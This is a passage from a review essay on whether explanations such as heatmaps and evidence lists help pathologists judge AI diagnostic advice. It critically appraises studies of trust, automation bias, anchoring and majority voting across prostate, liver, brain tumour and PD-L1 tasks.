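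In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who reported more trust in an AI system, and more intention to rely on it, followed its advice more often. But the correlation was 0.425, so the ratings accounted for only about 18% of the variation in behaviour.

One reason for the gap is that a rating covers the whole tool, while clinicians decide whether to follow it case by case. A pathologist who rates the software highly will still dismiss a mark that sits on pen ink, and one who distrusts it may follow it on a hard case because they trust their own judgment even less. Self-confidence and the perceived risk of a mistake both affect reliance, according to Schemmer and colleagues, and time pressure probably does too. Raees and Papangelis add that people may rate a system highly simply because it tends to agree with them, in which case it has hardly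 influenced their decisions.

Even where trust predicts behaviour, it may predict following the AI whether or not the AI is right. In the hotel experiment, participants with higher trust corrected more of their own errors but also gave up more of their correct answers. They rated their trust after the last review, so the ratings may partly reflect how they had already used the advice. On this evidence, raising trust improves decisions only if the tool is right often enough when it and the user disagree. The common argument for explanations assumes the improvement without that condition.

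### Isolating the effect of an explanation

To measure the effect of an explanation, a study should give pathologists the same AI advice on the same cases and randomly assign them to see it with or without the explanation. Comparing pathologists who use a tool that explains its advice with pathologists who have no tool can't isolate that effect, because the advice alone may account for the whole difference.

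The cases must also include enough AI errors. In the 100-case example, relative self-reliance is calculated from only five cases, so a single decision changes it by 20 percentage points. Schemmer and colleagues dealt with this by giving each person eight reviews that their AI had classified correctly and eight that it had not, even though the AI was 86% accurate. Participants therefore received wrong advice much more often than the AI would normally give it, and anyone who noticed may have become warier than they would be at work.

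Researchers have to analyse right and wrong advice separately, because the overall share of appropriate decisions can rise without any improvement in judgement. If the AI's advice is right in 80% of cases, and an explanation makes people 5 percentage points more likely to follow any advice, the overall share gains 4 points from the right advice and loses 1 from the wrong, a net gain of 3. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that written explanations raised this share by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But the explanations changed how often people followed the AI by about the same amount whether it was right or wrong, so the study gives no evidence that they helped people tell the difference.

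The order of the conditions also matters. In Nicolson and colleagues' study, every participant worked first without the AI, then with its estimates, and finally with explanations added. Confidence rose at the last stage, while trust and reliance did not change significantly. However, the researchers acknowledge that some participants may have felt more confident only because they were doing the task for the third time. Giving half the group the explanations before the plain estimates would have helped to separate the effect of the explanations from that of repetition.

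In *Majority Voting of Doctors Improves Appropriateness of AI Reliance in Pathology*, Gu, Yang and colleagues (2024) applied the two rates to pathologists and trainees looking for mitoses in brain tumours. Participants read the images unaided, then again with AI at least three months later. The gap made the first answers harder to remember, but it also means that some answers may have changed for reasons unrelated to the AI, because pathologists don't always read the same image the same way twice. Participants could open a card explaining each AI mark, but 14 of the 29 who used the AI never opened one. No group used the AI without the cards, so the rates describe reliance on the tool as a whole. Comparing those who opened the cards with those who didn't would not isolate the effect of the explanations, because people who choose to read them may differ in other ways, such as being more careful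 or more doubtful.

Answering alone first may change how participants behave. Schemmer and colleagues acknowledge that it can make people less likely to over-rely, or can anchor them to their first answer, which may be why their participants corrected so few errors. This matters less for software that shows its output after the diagnosis, but the two-step procedure probably underestimates automation bias for a tool that highlights regions as soon as the slide opens.

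Who takes part also matters. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used laypeople or online workers. Someone guessing whether a hotel review is fake has little to check an explanation against, while a pathologist can compare it with the glands on the slide.

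## What pathologists say when they are shown explanations

Few researchers have shown explanations to pathologists, and those who have mostly asked for opinions. Their studies are also small.

### Five heatmaps for prostate biopsies

Manz and colleagues showed five kinds of heatmap to all 15 pathologists at the University Hospital of Augsburg in Germany. They wanted to know which heatmap best suited the model they had built, which assigns Gleason grades tile by tile, and whether heatmaps make pathologists more willing to accept AI. Nine of the pathologists had worked in the field for five years or less, and about half had no experience with AI in pathology.

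Two of the methods, Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++, colour broad areas of tissue. The other three work at the level of pixels: integrated gradients; guided backpropagation, which tends to pick out edges and small shapes; and a simple gradient method that the study calls a saliency map. (Other papers use "saliency map" for any heatmap of what mattered to a model.)

The pathologists took part in groups of up to five, in sessions of 60 to 90 minutes with one or two researchers present. The screen showed four copies of each slide: one plain, one with the AI's grades, one with a class-based overlay showing what supported a particular grade, and one with a general overlay that averaged over all the classes. For each method, the pathologists rated several statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree) and said which of the two overlays they preferred. They then ranked the five methods and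 answered eight questions about the AI as a whole. Each pathologist evaluated between one and five of the ten slides, which gave 44 evaluations.

The pathologists put Grad-CAM++ first in 29 of 44 rankings (65.9%), and Grad-CAM came second overall. They gave Grad-CAM++ an average of 3.95 for how well the marked areas matched the regions of interest, and the saliency map 3.30. Grad-CAM++ scored 3.89 for being transparent and understandable, compared with 3.25 for the saliency map and 3.14 for guided backpropagation. The significant differences in these ratings were all between Grad-CAM++ and the pixel-level methods, so the only evidence that pathologists prefer it to Grad-CAM comes from the rankings.

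The question about regions of interest measures plausibility. The study did not test whether the best-liked map was also the most faithful to the model.

On the general questions, respondents agreed in 36 of the 44 answers that the explanations made the AI easier to understand, in 29 that they were helpful, and in 27 that they made it more trustworthy. Manz and colleagues conclude that explanations can build trust in a tool like theirs, but they call the work a pilot study and want larger studies to follow.

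There are two reasons to be cautious about the 27. Every participant saw the heatmaps, so anyone who said that trust had "improved" was comparing the tool with a version they had never used. Manz and colleagues also chose slides on which the AI's grading was generally accurate, so the study can't show whether heatmaps would have made pathologists trust a wrong grade more. They list the detection of misclassified slides as a question for later work.

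The 44 answers also came from only 15 people. Someone who evaluated five slides counts five times as much as someone who evaluated one, and a person who likes heatmaps on the first slide will probably like them on the fifth. Six people could have supplied all 27 favourable answers. The people who had built the tool introduced the study and stayed in the room, so some participants may have given favourable answers out of politeness.

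### When red means two things

The colours on the general overlay confused the participants. The overlay ran from blue to red, with red for the areas that most influenced the model's output, but the pathologists were used to red as a sign of malignancy. The overlay of the AI's grades, on the same screen, used green for normal tissue, yellow for Gleason pattern 3, orange for pattern 4 and red for pattern 5.

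The model also has to recognise normal tissue, so healthy glands can influence its output and appear red on a general overlay. A pathologist who reads red as suspected cancer will think the software has made a mistake, or will search for a tumour it never suggested.

Participants also found it hard to distinguish the AI's grade from the explanation of that grade, so some of their ratings of the explanations may have been ratings of the grades, which were mostly right.

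The class-based overlay avoided the clash by using the Gleason colours, and it left out areas with little support for the grade. Pathologists preferred it to the general overlay in 31 of the 44 answers for Grad-CAM++ and 33 for Grad-CAM. Manz and colleagues think the familiar colours and simpler picture made it easier to read. It may also have appealed to pathologists because it looks more like a map of the grades.

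The general overlay for Grad-CAM accidentally had high and low importance swapped, so it highlighted the areas that mattered least, yet Grad-CAM still finished second of the five methods. The pathologists may have based their ranking on the class-based overlay shown beside it, so we can't conclude that they are unable to tell a heatmap from its opposite. Manz and colleagues take the ranking as a sign that pathologists like methods that highlight wide regions.

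When participants chose between the two overlays for Grad-CAM, 33 answers favoured the class-based overlay and 11 favoured the general one, which was inverted. For Grad-CAM++, whose general overlay was correct, 13 answers favoured the general overlay. The inverted overlay was therefore chosen only two fewer times than the correct one. The numbers are small, and some participants may have paid little attention to either general overlay, but the gap would probably have been bigger if they had checked the colours carefully against the tissue.

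### Pictures that suit the way pathologists think

Familiarity may partly explain why pathologists like heatmaps. In *The explainability paradox* (2022), Evans and colleagues compared five explanation formats, using software that counts Ki-67-positive nuclei as the example. The formats, which Plass and colleagues reproduce in their review, were saliency maps, concept attribution (scores for how much named features mattered), prototypes, counterfactuals and trust scores. A trust score estimates how uncertain the model is, not how much the user trusts it, and the software can overlay it on the areas of high uncertainty.

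Manz and colleagues report that pathologists preferred visual explanations because they mirror how pathologists think and fit easily into their work. This is plausible, but Ki-67 counting is especially suited to visual explanations. An overlay can mark every tumour nucleus as positive or negative, and the pathologist can check each mark against the brown or blue stain. Plass and colleagues suggest letting the user click on a misclassified cell to correct it. Pathologists cannot check a heatmap for a gene mutation nucleus by nucleus, even if it looks natural to them.

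Plass and colleagues also cite Evans and colleagues on the risk that ambiguous explanations will encourage confirmation bias. If a pathologist already believes that one corner of a tumour is growing fastest, and a vague red highlight covers that corner, they will probably take it as confirmation, although it may only reflect darker staining. A display that matches how pathologists think could make this mistake easier, because it gives them less reason to ask what the colours represent.

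Based on the same work, Plass and colleagues propose an interactive display that gives explanations on request and lets the user ask the model "why" and "what if" questions. The pathologist with the red cloud could then check their interpretation by asking how lighter staining would change the output, which they can't do with a fixed heatmap.

### Evidence that a pathologist can accept or reject

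xPath, a research tool for grading meningioma (a type of brain tumour), allows some of this back-and-forth. Gu, Liang and colleagues (2022), who describe it in *Improving Workflow Integration with xPath*, first interviewed four pathologists with an average of 21 years' experience. The pathologists wanted to be able to trace any diagnosis from the AI back to the tissue that supported it.

The tool therefore presents its evidence in layers:

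1. At the top is a suggested grade from 1 to 3, under the guidelines of the World Health Organization (WHO).
2. Below it is a list of eight criteria, such as the number of mitoses and the presence of necrosis. An arrow points to the criterion that decided the grade.
3. Clicking on a criterion brings up image samples of the evidence for it. Each possible mitosis comes with a probability, a confidence level and a saliency map made with Grad-CAM++.
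4. Clicking on a sample takes the pathologist to that spot on the whole-slide image.

The pathologist can approve a sample, reject it or mark it as uncertain, and xPath then updates the grade. Under the WHO guidelines, 4 to 19 mitoses in ten neighbouring high-power fields (each the area visible at 400× magnification) make a meningioma grade 2. If xPath finds 12 and the pathologist rejects nine, the remaining count of three no longer supports grade 2. As in GleasonXAI, a fixed rule turns the features into a grade, but the networks that find the features are opaque, and the saliency map is the only clue to why a network classified a particular cell as a mitosis.

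Twelve pathology professionals from three US medical centres, eight of them residents still in training, tried xPath in remote sessions of about 70 minutes. Each graded one case with an ordinary slide viewer and one to four with xPath. They gave the correct grade in 7 of 12 cases with the viewer and 17 of 20 with xPath. The difference is not statistically significant (p is about 0.12 by Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small counts), even before allowing for repeated answers from the same people. Because the viewer had no AI, even a larger study of this design could not separate the effect of the explanations from that of the AI itself.

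Participants rated xPath favorably on seven-point scales, giving it 5.58 for explainability and 5.83 for its ability to help them grade meningiomas. Their confidence in the accuracy of their own diagnoses with it averaged 6.00. Gu and colleagues discuss the last two ratings under trust, though one measures usefulness and the other diagnostic confidence. They did not ask either question about the ordinary viewer, so we can't tell whether xPath raised confidence.

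Participants said that grading took much less effort with xPath than with the viewer, although the average effort rating for xPath, 0.91 on a scale that starts at 1, must contain an error. But they spent an average of 7 minutes 13 seconds on each case with xPath, 1 minute 17 seconds longer than with the viewer. Gu and colleagues think participants spent the extra time examining the AI's findings in addition to their usual reading. The work may still have felt easier, since clicking through a list of candidates is less tedious than searching for mitoses at high magnification.

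The participants also rated the parts of the display separately, for how helpful they were:

| Part of the display | Average rating out of 7 |
| --- | --- |
| Analysis of several criteria together | 6.50 |
| List of evidence for each criterion | 6.00 |
| Saliency map | 5.17 |
| Confidence level | 3.92 |
| Probability | 3.83 |

The two highest ratings went to the parts that organise findings a pathologist can check by eye. The numbers were rated lowest, partly because they were hard to read on the screen, so their ratings don't prove that pathologists have no use for a model's uncertainty. One participant could usually see what the saliency map was highlighting, while another found it "a little bit confusing". On some samples the colour was scattered over the whole image, and on others the map highlighted the wrong place. Gu and colleagues add that a pathologist may need a reason, such as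 the jagged boundary of the cell, as well as a location.

The map showed one participant that the AI had probably counted some neutrophils, a type of white blood cell, as mitoses. This gave the participant a good reason to trust those detections less.

Participants found it harder to catch features that xPath had missed. In all three cases they graded wrongly with xPath, the grade was too low, which Gu and colleagues attribute to over-reliance. The participants had spent most of their effort on the evidence xPath presented and missed features it had failed to detect. One said, "I would forget that I should look at the entire case myself." Because each explanation was attached to a finding, the explanations could not have alerted participants to features xPath had not detected.

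### Pathologists who would accept a black box

If pathologists distrusted AI because it lacked explanations, they might be expected to say so when asked what they need. Researchers in Leeds set out to test the theory that a pathologist who understands why a tool marked regions of interest will be confident that it found all of them, and will then examine less of the slide. King, Wright and colleagues (2023) had assembled this theory from 101 documents for *What Works Where and How for Uptake and Impact of Artificial Intelligence*.

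As the xPath errors show, knowing why a tool marked one group of glands does little to help a pathologist judge whether it overlooked another. The theory came from the literature on AI in medicine and from general models of how people take up new technology, not from tests with pathologists. The review cautions that the call for explainable AI may rest on a misunderstanding of what current methods can offer for individual decisions. It gives the example of medicines, which doctors prescribe on the strength of rigorous trials even when scientists only partly understand how they work.

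*How, for whom, and in what contexts will artificial intelligence be adopted* (King, Williams and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews held to examine the theory with 20 consultants (senior specialists) and five trainees at five National Health Service trusts in the north of England. It was published a few months before the review. The interviewer asked what people thought of AI being a black box, but did not ask about explainable AI directly. Some were concerned, but most did not mind as long as a proper evaluation had shown that the tool was accurate and useful. A few had reservations about explainable AI itself, because requiring AI to always be explainable might limit what it can do.

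Several interviewees said that pathologists are black boxes too. A trainee works through the layers and cell types in order, but an experienced pathologist may recognise a disease at a glance and struggle to explain how. One interviewee pointed out that doctors in other departments like to look at X-rays themselves but accept pathology reports without question. Their trust in pathologists seems to depend more on training and reputation than on explanations, though the comparison has limits because a colleague can answer questions about a difficult case.

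The interviewees wanted to know which data the developers had used to train and test the tool. They wanted trials on ordinary slides, including badly stained ones, and evidence that the tool helped patients. They also wanted each department to run its own tests, and individual pathologists to have time to learn the tool's strengths and weaknesses before using it on real cases.

Most pathologists supported tools that mark regions of interest, but they worried that they might look closely at the highlighted part and less thoroughly at the rest, as happened in the three xPath cases. Some therefore wanted to read the slide first and use the AI as a check, as the makers of Paige Prostate and Galen intend. King and colleagues revised their theory to match. In the new version, pathologists are confident that they have missed nothing relevant because they have already checked the slide, and the marks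 serve as a second look.

The paper concludes that trust does not require explainable AI, but the interviews cannot establish this. The interviewees had never used AI, so they were predicting their own reactions. Someone who has never had to decide whether to overrule a high-confidence flag on a difficult biopsy may not know what they would want to see when making that decision. The paper is also inconsistent, because its text says explainable AI is no longer a required feature while its table of revised theories still lists it for three of the four uses, including tools that mark regions. King and colleagues mention a survey in which radiologists wanted both evaluation and understandable algorithms, so the interviewees' view may be particular to pathology.

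### Feeling that one understands

The Augsburg and English results can be reconciled, because a pathologist could honestly answer yes to both studies' questions. Manz and colleagues asked people who had just seen explanations whether these had improved trust, while King and colleagues asked people who had seen none whether they could do without them.

The third premise of the argument for explanations is the stronger claim that understanding is what raises trust. Most of the Augsburg answers fit that claim, but at least nine reported better understanding without more trust, since 36 agreed that the explanations made the AI easier to comprehend and only 27 agreed that they made it more trustworthy.

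It is also unclear how much the participants understood, because neither Manz and colleagues nor Gu and colleagues report testing this, for instance by asking what a red area meant. In Augsburg, some people would evidently have answered wrongly. The ratings therefore link trust to a feeling of understanding, and an inverted map that looks clear might produce that feeling as well as a correct one. Real understanding can also give a user reason to trust a tool less, as it did for the participant who noticed the neutrophils.

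Some of the trust may have come from pathologists' own ability to check the AI's grades. In Augsburg, pathologists who examined prostate slides more often also rated the AI's grades as more trustworthy (correlation 0.63), perhaps because they were better able to see that the grades were right. The study had only 15 participants and tested several correlations, so this is weak evidence, but it fits what pathologists said elsewhere. One xPath user would "have more faith" in the tool if it found every candidate, even if that meant having to click away false alarms, and the English interviewees wanted time to learn where a tool fails.

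So far, self-reports support a modest version of the premise that explanations increase trust. Many pathologists like to see some basis for the AI's output, and most answers in one hospital linked it to greater trust. Researchers could test whether understanding is the cause by adding a group with an inverted heatmap to a randomised comparison, and checking what each group thinks the colours mean before asking about trust. If the inverted heatmap raised trust as much as the correct one, the pathologists would be responding to the presence of a heatmap rather than to what it shows.

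## What pathologists do when the AI is right or wrong

Three research groups have compared pathologists' answers with and without AI and recorded what happened when the AI was wrong. All three provided some kind of explanation with the AI's advice, so their results show how well pathologists reject bad advice when they have an explanation.

### Telling two liver cancers apart

Hepatocellular carcinoma and cholangiocarcinoma are the two most common cancers that start in the liver. The difference matters because a liver transplant is a standard treatment for the first but often unsuitable for the second. In *Impact of a deep learning assistant on the histopathologic classification of liver cancer* (Kiani, Uyumazturk and colleagues, 2020), 11 pathologists at Stanford were asked to tell the two apart on 80 whole-slide images. Each pathologist read every slide once alone and once with an AI assistant,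 at least two weeks apart.

The pathologist cropped a square of tumour half a millimetre wide and uploaded it to the assistant. In every assisted case, the screen then showed a probability for each diagnosis and a heatmap of the areas most consistent with each one. The heatmaps were made with class activation mapping, the method that Grad-CAM developed from.

The pathologists' accuracy was 89.8% without the assistant and 91.4% with it, but the difference was not statistically significant. It became significant when Kiani and colleagues excluded two pathologists who did not fit their categories of experience. Those two had been the most accurate group without the assistant and did worse with it, so the result for the other nine is weak evidence of a benefit.

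The average combines two opposite effects. Pathologists' odds of a correct diagnosis were 4.289 times their unassisted odds on the same cases when the assistant was right, and 0.253 times when it was wrong. For a pathologist who would get 90% of a set of cases right alone (odds of 9 to 1), these ratios correspond to about 97% with right advice and 69% with wrong advice. Both effects appeared at every level of experience, including among three specialists who had diagnosed these cancers for years.

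The effects also varied with tumour grade, which the researchers used as a measure of difficulty. Grade 3 tumours are the hardest because they have lost most features of their original tissue. The counts below are calculated from the paper's percentages and totals.

| Tumour grade | Correct without AI | Correct with right advice | Correct with wrong advice | Correct with AI overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
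| 1 and 2 | 706 of 770 (92%) | 654 of 666 (98%) | 68 of 104 (65%) | 722 of 770 (94%) |
| 3 | 84 of 110 (76%) | 71 of 75 (95%) | 11 of 35 (31%) | 82 of 110 (75%) |
| All | 790 of 880 (90%) | 725 of 741 (98%) | 79 of 139 (57%) | 804 of 880 (91%) |

On the hardest tumours, the assistant gave no benefit. Pathologists seem to have relied on it most for grade 3 tumours, where it was wrong in 32% of readings, compared with 14% of the others. Relying on advice when unsure makes sense only if the advice is reliable on hard cases. A probability close to 50% could have warned the pathologists, provided that the model was also less certain when it was wrong.

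The fall from 76% to 31% probably exaggerates the harm, because tumours the model gets wrong may be harder for people too. The odds ratios avoid this problem by comparing readings of the same cases.

Pathologists accepted many wrong predictions despite the heatmap. The heatmap may have encouraged this, because a class activation map highlights whatever tissue best fits a diagnosis, even a wrong one. But it's equally possible that they would have accepted more wrong predictions without it.

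This is an early result from a weak model. Its developers trained it on tiles from 20 slides, a tiny fraction of the number used to train Paige Prostate, and it was 84% accurate, less than the pathologists working alone. A better model would give wrong advice less often, but pathologists might also check it less carefully.

### Estimating tumour cells against the clock

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 people who work in pathology, 25 of them pathologists, to estimate what percentage of the cells in an image were tumour cells. Laboratories need this figure because a genetic test can miss a mutation if the sample contains too little tumour DNA. Participants assessed 20 images without AI and then, after a two-week break, the same 20 with AI. Half the images in each round had a ten-second countdown. The image blurred when three-quarters of the time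 had gone, but participants could still answer after the countdown ended.

*When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues, 2024) describes the screen most fully. It appears to report the same experiment, since the participants, task and images match. The screen showed the AI's percentage next to the image, with two example cells: the tumour cell and the non-tumour cell that the model had detected with most confidence. A slider added a coloured dot to every detected cell, red for tumour and teal for the rest.

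The dots are easier to check than most explanations, because the AI's percentage comes from counting the cells they mark. If many red dots sit on inflammatory cells, the percentage is too high. The two example cells are less helpful because they are the model's most confident detections, which are probably among its most accurate and reveal little about the doubtful ones. Pathologists can hardly check either in ten seconds.

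The AI was highly accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the rest. Using it still reduced the average error, from 13.6 percentage points to 11.7 without the countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it.

To measure automation bias, Rosbach and colleagues checked whether each estimate fell on the correct side of 25%, the minimum for one kind of DNA sequencing. In 38 of the 560 assisted estimates (about 7%), a participant who had been on the correct side without the AI switched to the wrong side with it, matching the AI's own error. In 29 others, a participant switched from the wrong side to the correct one, again matching the AI. Participants who switched to the AI's side were therefore wrong more often than right, even though their estimates became more accurate on average.

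The 7% is a share of all 560 estimates, including those where the AI was on the correct side of the 25% cutoff and those where the participant was already wrong. Neither could produce this error, so the figure doesn't show how often participants accepted wrong advice. If only 150 of the 560 could have produced it, for example, participants made the error about a quarter of the time. Some of the 38 errors may also be ordinary variation, because an estimate near the cutoff can easily cross it on a second reading, and no group repeated the task without AI for comparison.

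Automation bias was no more common under the countdown, with 19 cases in each condition. The average error in these cases was larger under the countdown (27.8 points compared with 19.4), but with so few cases and such a wide spread, the difference could easily be due to chance.

The researchers also looked for anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has seen. They fitted an equation that predicts each assisted estimate from the participant's first estimate and the AI's:

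$$\text{assisted estimate} \approx \beta_0 + 0.55 \times \text{first estimate} + 0.44 \times \text{AI's estimate}$$

Among participants with the same first estimate, an AI estimate 10 points higher was associated with a final answer 4.4 points higher. This difference was 4.1 points without the countdown and 4.8 with it, which Rosbach and colleagues interpret as stronger anchoring under time pressure.

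Some of this movement towards the AI's estimate would happen even if nobody paid attention to the AI. Suppose 40% of the cells are tumour, the AI's estimate is 40%, and a pathologist first guesses 20%. A second look will probably bring the pathologist closer to 40%, and the equation counts this as movement towards the AI. The countdown also made people's own estimates less accurate, which could by itself give the AI's estimate more weight in the equation.

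Participants gave the AI's estimate a weight of 0.74 when it was closer to the truth than their own first estimate, and 0.30 when it was further away. Random variation between the two readings also widens this gap, but the result suggests that pathologists can partly tell good advice from bad. They still moved some way towards estimates that were worse than their own.

More experienced participants relied on the AI less. Reliance averaged 0.51 on a scale from 0 (ignoring the AI) to 1 (adopting its estimate), and it fell by 0.06 with each step up through four bands of experience. People with more than 15 years' experience would therefore score about 0.18 lower than those with less than five, although only two participants were in the lowest band. Some of this lower reliance may come from giving good advice too little weight. Kiani and colleagues found that wrong advice did harm at every level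 of experience, but each group had only two or three people, so their study was unlikely to detect a modest difference between groups.

Participants who were more confident in their unaided estimates relied on the AI slightly less, though this result was borderline. Those who were more confident in their assisted estimates relied on it more. Participants rated their confidence after answering, so agreeing with the AI may have made them more confident, rather than confidence leading them to rely on it.

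### When the pathologist and the AI make the same mistake

In the earlier paper, Rosbach and colleagues looked for confirmation bias in cases where the person and the AI are wrong in the same way. The usual reliance measures leave these cases out.

The researchers looked at cases where the participant's estimate was wrong by more than five points both before and after seeing the AI's figure. In 78 cases, the AI was wrong in the same direction and within 15 points of the participant's first estimate. Here the AI's figure had a weight of 0.60, compared with 0.25 for the participant's own estimate. In 139 cases where the AI's figure was further away, the weights were 0.43 for the AI and 0.47 for the participant. They conclude that pathologists gave more weight to advice that matched their own mistake.

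The comparison is uneven, though, because a case could enter the first group only if the final estimate was wrong in the same direction as the AI's, while the second group had no such rule. The rule leaves out some cases where a participant did not follow the AI, which makes the AI's influence look stronger. Separate weights are also hard to work out when two estimates are almost the same.

The confidence ratings are easier to interpret. Participants gave an average of 3.87 out of 5 when the AI shared their error and 3.24 when its figure was further away. All these final estimates were wrong, so people were surer of their mistakes when the AI seemed to confirm them. (The images in the first group may also have looked easier.)

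The pattern of confirmation bias became weaker under the countdown, although Rosbach and colleagues had expected it to become stronger. They suggest that people in a hurry tend to follow the AI whether or not it matches their own view.

### Finding dividing cells, alone and by majority vote

Gu and colleagues gave users more control in their study of mitoses. The 32 participants, who ranged from medical students to specialists in brain tumours, searched 48 images containing 88 mitoses. In the AI round, boxes marked the cells the software had classified as mitoses. Users could hide the boxes or change the software's sensitivity, and they also saw a warning to rely on their own judgement. Right-clicking a box opened an explanation card with a Grad-CAM++ heatmap, the model's confidence, the likely phase of cell division and ten similar cells.

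Participants who used the AI opened the card for an average of 14.5% of the boxes and kept it open for about four seconds. Gu and colleagues suspect that time pressure outweighed the benefit of reading the explanations. Eight people kept the boxes hidden most of the time and turned them on briefly for each image.

On average, participants corrected 77.9% of their own errors when the AI was right and kept 73.5% of their own correct answers when it was wrong. They gave up about a quarter of those correct answers even though the screen showed a warning and they could open an explanation with one click.

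The researchers then tested whether a group would do better. They formed random groups of three or more participants and counted a cell as a mitosis if most of the group had reported it. The participants never met or discussed the images. In the table, precision is the share of reported mitoses that were real, and recall is the share of real mitoses that were reported.

| Measure | One person with AI | Vote of three | Vote of nine | AI alone |
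| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Own errors corrected | 77.9% | 85.2% | 87.8% | – |
| Own correct answers kept | 73.5% | 96.4% | 96.7% | – |
| Precision | 82.4% | 90.2% | 93.4% | 96.1% |
| Recall | 81.7% | 84.3% | 85.0% | 84.1% |

Voting works because a majority of the group rarely accepts the AI's mistakes. Both reliance rates improved by a statistically significant amount even in groups of three. Precision improved significantly only in groups of five or more, and recall did not improve significantly at any group size tested.

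Voting alone can't explain the full rise from 73.5% to 96.4%. If three people each have a 73.5% chance of keeping a correct answer and decide independently, a majority will keep it about 83% of the time. The rest of the rise probably comes from counting different cases. A group's rate includes only cases that most of its members got right at first, and these are likely to be easier.

Participants also received a report on their mistakes after the first round and could consult it for two weeks. Even after the three-month gap, some of them, especially trainees, may have corrected errors because of what they had learned rather than because of the AI.

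The AI alone had higher precision than individuals or groups, and higher recall than the average individual using it. On these images, many participants would have done better by accepting all its marks. That doesn't justify doing so in practice, because the AI might make more errors on slides from other laboratories. Voting multiplies the time pathologists spend, so laboratories could probably use it only for difficult cases.

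### More agreement on PD-L1

PD-L1 is a protein that helps some tumours evade the immune system. Doctors use the amount in a tissue sample to decide which patients should receive certain immunotherapy drugs. *Augmented reality microscopy to bridge trust between AI and pathologists* (Badve, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) tested a microscope that overlays the output of an AI model for PD-L1 scoring on the pathologist's view of the tissue. The test used difficult regions of gastroesophageal biopsies.

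With the AI, any two pathologists agreed on 91% of cases, up from 77%. All 11 agreed on 69%, up from 43%. The number of cases that all 11 scored at 5 or more, a cut-off that doctors use for treatment, rose by 31%.

Badve and colleagues wanted to gauge pathologists' trust in the model. If pathologists all moved towards its score, they would be expected to agree more with each other. But they could also agree more without particularly trusting the model, if the overlay drew their attention to the same stained cells and they then judged those cells for themselves. Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by including some deliberately wrong scores and seeing which pathologists follow them.

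Agreement doesn't show that the scores are accurate either. Suppose a sample's true score is 4, and four pathologists working alone give it 3, 4, 5 and 6. Two of them are on the correct side of the cut-off. If the AI's score is 6 and all four adopt it, they agree perfectly but are all wrong. The 31% rise could mean more patients would get a drug that helps them, or more would get one that doesn't. To find out which, researchers would need a reference score from an expert panel, or records of how patients responded to treatment.

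Agreement is still valuable, because a patient's treatment shouldn't depend on which pathologist reads the slide. However, treatment could start to depend on which software the hospital uses. In lung cancer, *Comparative performance of PD‐L1 scoring by pathologists and AI algorithms* reports excellent agreement among pathologists but lower agreement than expected between them and two commercial algorithms. If pathologists at one hospital adopted an algorithm's scores, they could agree more with each other and less with pathologists elsewhere.

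*Artificial Intelligence in Cervical Cytology*, a review of tools for cervical screening, describes a preliminary study in which an AI microscope improved sensitivity for some kinds of abnormal sample. Agreement in classifying samples also rose, from 0.649 to 0.706. Measuring both provides better evidence than measuring agreement alone, although sensitivity can also rise because readers call more samples abnormal.

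### The missing comparison

None of these studies compared the same advice with and without an explanation.

| Study | On the screen without AI | Added with AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kiani and colleagues | Whole-slide image | Two probabilities and a heatmap |
| Rosbach and colleagues (both papers) | Tissue image | Percentage, two example cells, optional dots on all detected cells |
| Gu and colleagues | Tissue image | Boxes and a warning, with an explanation card on request |
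| Badve and colleagues | Tissue under the microscope | Overlay of the model's output |

The liver study's published results don't show whether the heatmap protected pathologists from wrong advice or misled them. Pathologists were right in 57% of readings with wrong advice, but that could be higher or lower than it would have been without the heatmap. The example cells and dots in the tumour-cell experiment may likewise have strengthened anchoring by making the AI's figure look well founded, or weakened it by exposing miscounted cells. Rosbach and colleagues suspect that the example cells increased trust and therefore reliance, but everyone who saw the AI's estimate also saw the cells, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the cells from that of the estimate.

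A randomised trial that varied only the heatmap would have to be fairly large. Suppose pathologists given wrong advice are right 57% of the time without a heatmap and 70% with one. For an 80% chance of detecting that difference, each group would need about 210 readings with wrong advice. Pathologists in the liver study received wrong advice about 13 times each, so a similar trial would need around 17 people per group, or 34 in total, three times as many as took part in that study. The true number would be higher, because several answers from one pathologist provide less information than the same number from different people. Including more slides that the AI gets wrong would reduce the number of pathologists needed, but could make them warier of its advice.

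## Experiments that add or vary explanations in other specialties

Researchers in radiology, dermatology and other specialties have made a comparison that pathology lacks, by giving clinicians AI advice with and without an explanation, or with different kinds of explanation. But they use "explanation" loosely, and in some experiments it means a box around part of the image, which in pathology is often the tool's ordinary output.

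### Heatmaps added to a prediction

In *Evaluating the Clinical Utility of Artificial Intelligence Assistance and its Explanation*, Jin, Fatehi and colleagues asked 35 neurosurgeons, most of them trainees, to decide whether each of 25 brain MRI scans showed a lower-grade glioma or a glioblastoma, the most aggressive grade of this tumour. The neurosurgeons first answered alone, then could change their answer after seeing the AI's answer and again after seeing a heatmap. The AI was right on 22 of the 25 scans. The researchers had compared 16 heatmap methods and chosen the one that best reflected what drove the model's output, so an unfaithful heatmap is less likely to explain their result than it would be in most studies.

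The doctors' average accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with the AI's answer, and 88.5% with both the answer and the heatmap. The gain from adding the heatmap was not statistically significant, and doctors with both kinds of help did no better than the AI alone.

The paper's counts of individual decisions show how little the heatmap changed. Before seeing any advice, the doctors were wrong 94 times when the AI was right, and right 50 times when the AI was wrong. The AI's answer alone led them to correct 36 of the 94 errors and give up 8 of the 50 correct answers. The heatmap then changed only 13 of 759 decisions:

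- Six moved to the AI's correct answer.
- Two moved to the AI's wrong answer.
- Three dropped an error that the doctor had shared with the AI.
- Two dropped a correct answer that the AI had also given.

The net gain was five correct decisions. Before the heatmap appeared, the doctors and the AI agreed on a wrong answer 47 times, and the heatmap exposed three of those errors. The design may understate the heatmap's effect, because the doctors had just answered twice about the same scan and may have been reluctant to change their minds again.

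The doctors' trust in the AI rose from 5.3 to 6.7 on a scale from 0 to 10 when they saw its test results, before they had read any scans. After 25 scans with predictions and heatmaps, it was 6.6. About two-thirds of the doctors asked for the heatmap on fewer than 30% of scans, and they were more likely to want it when they disagreed with the AI.

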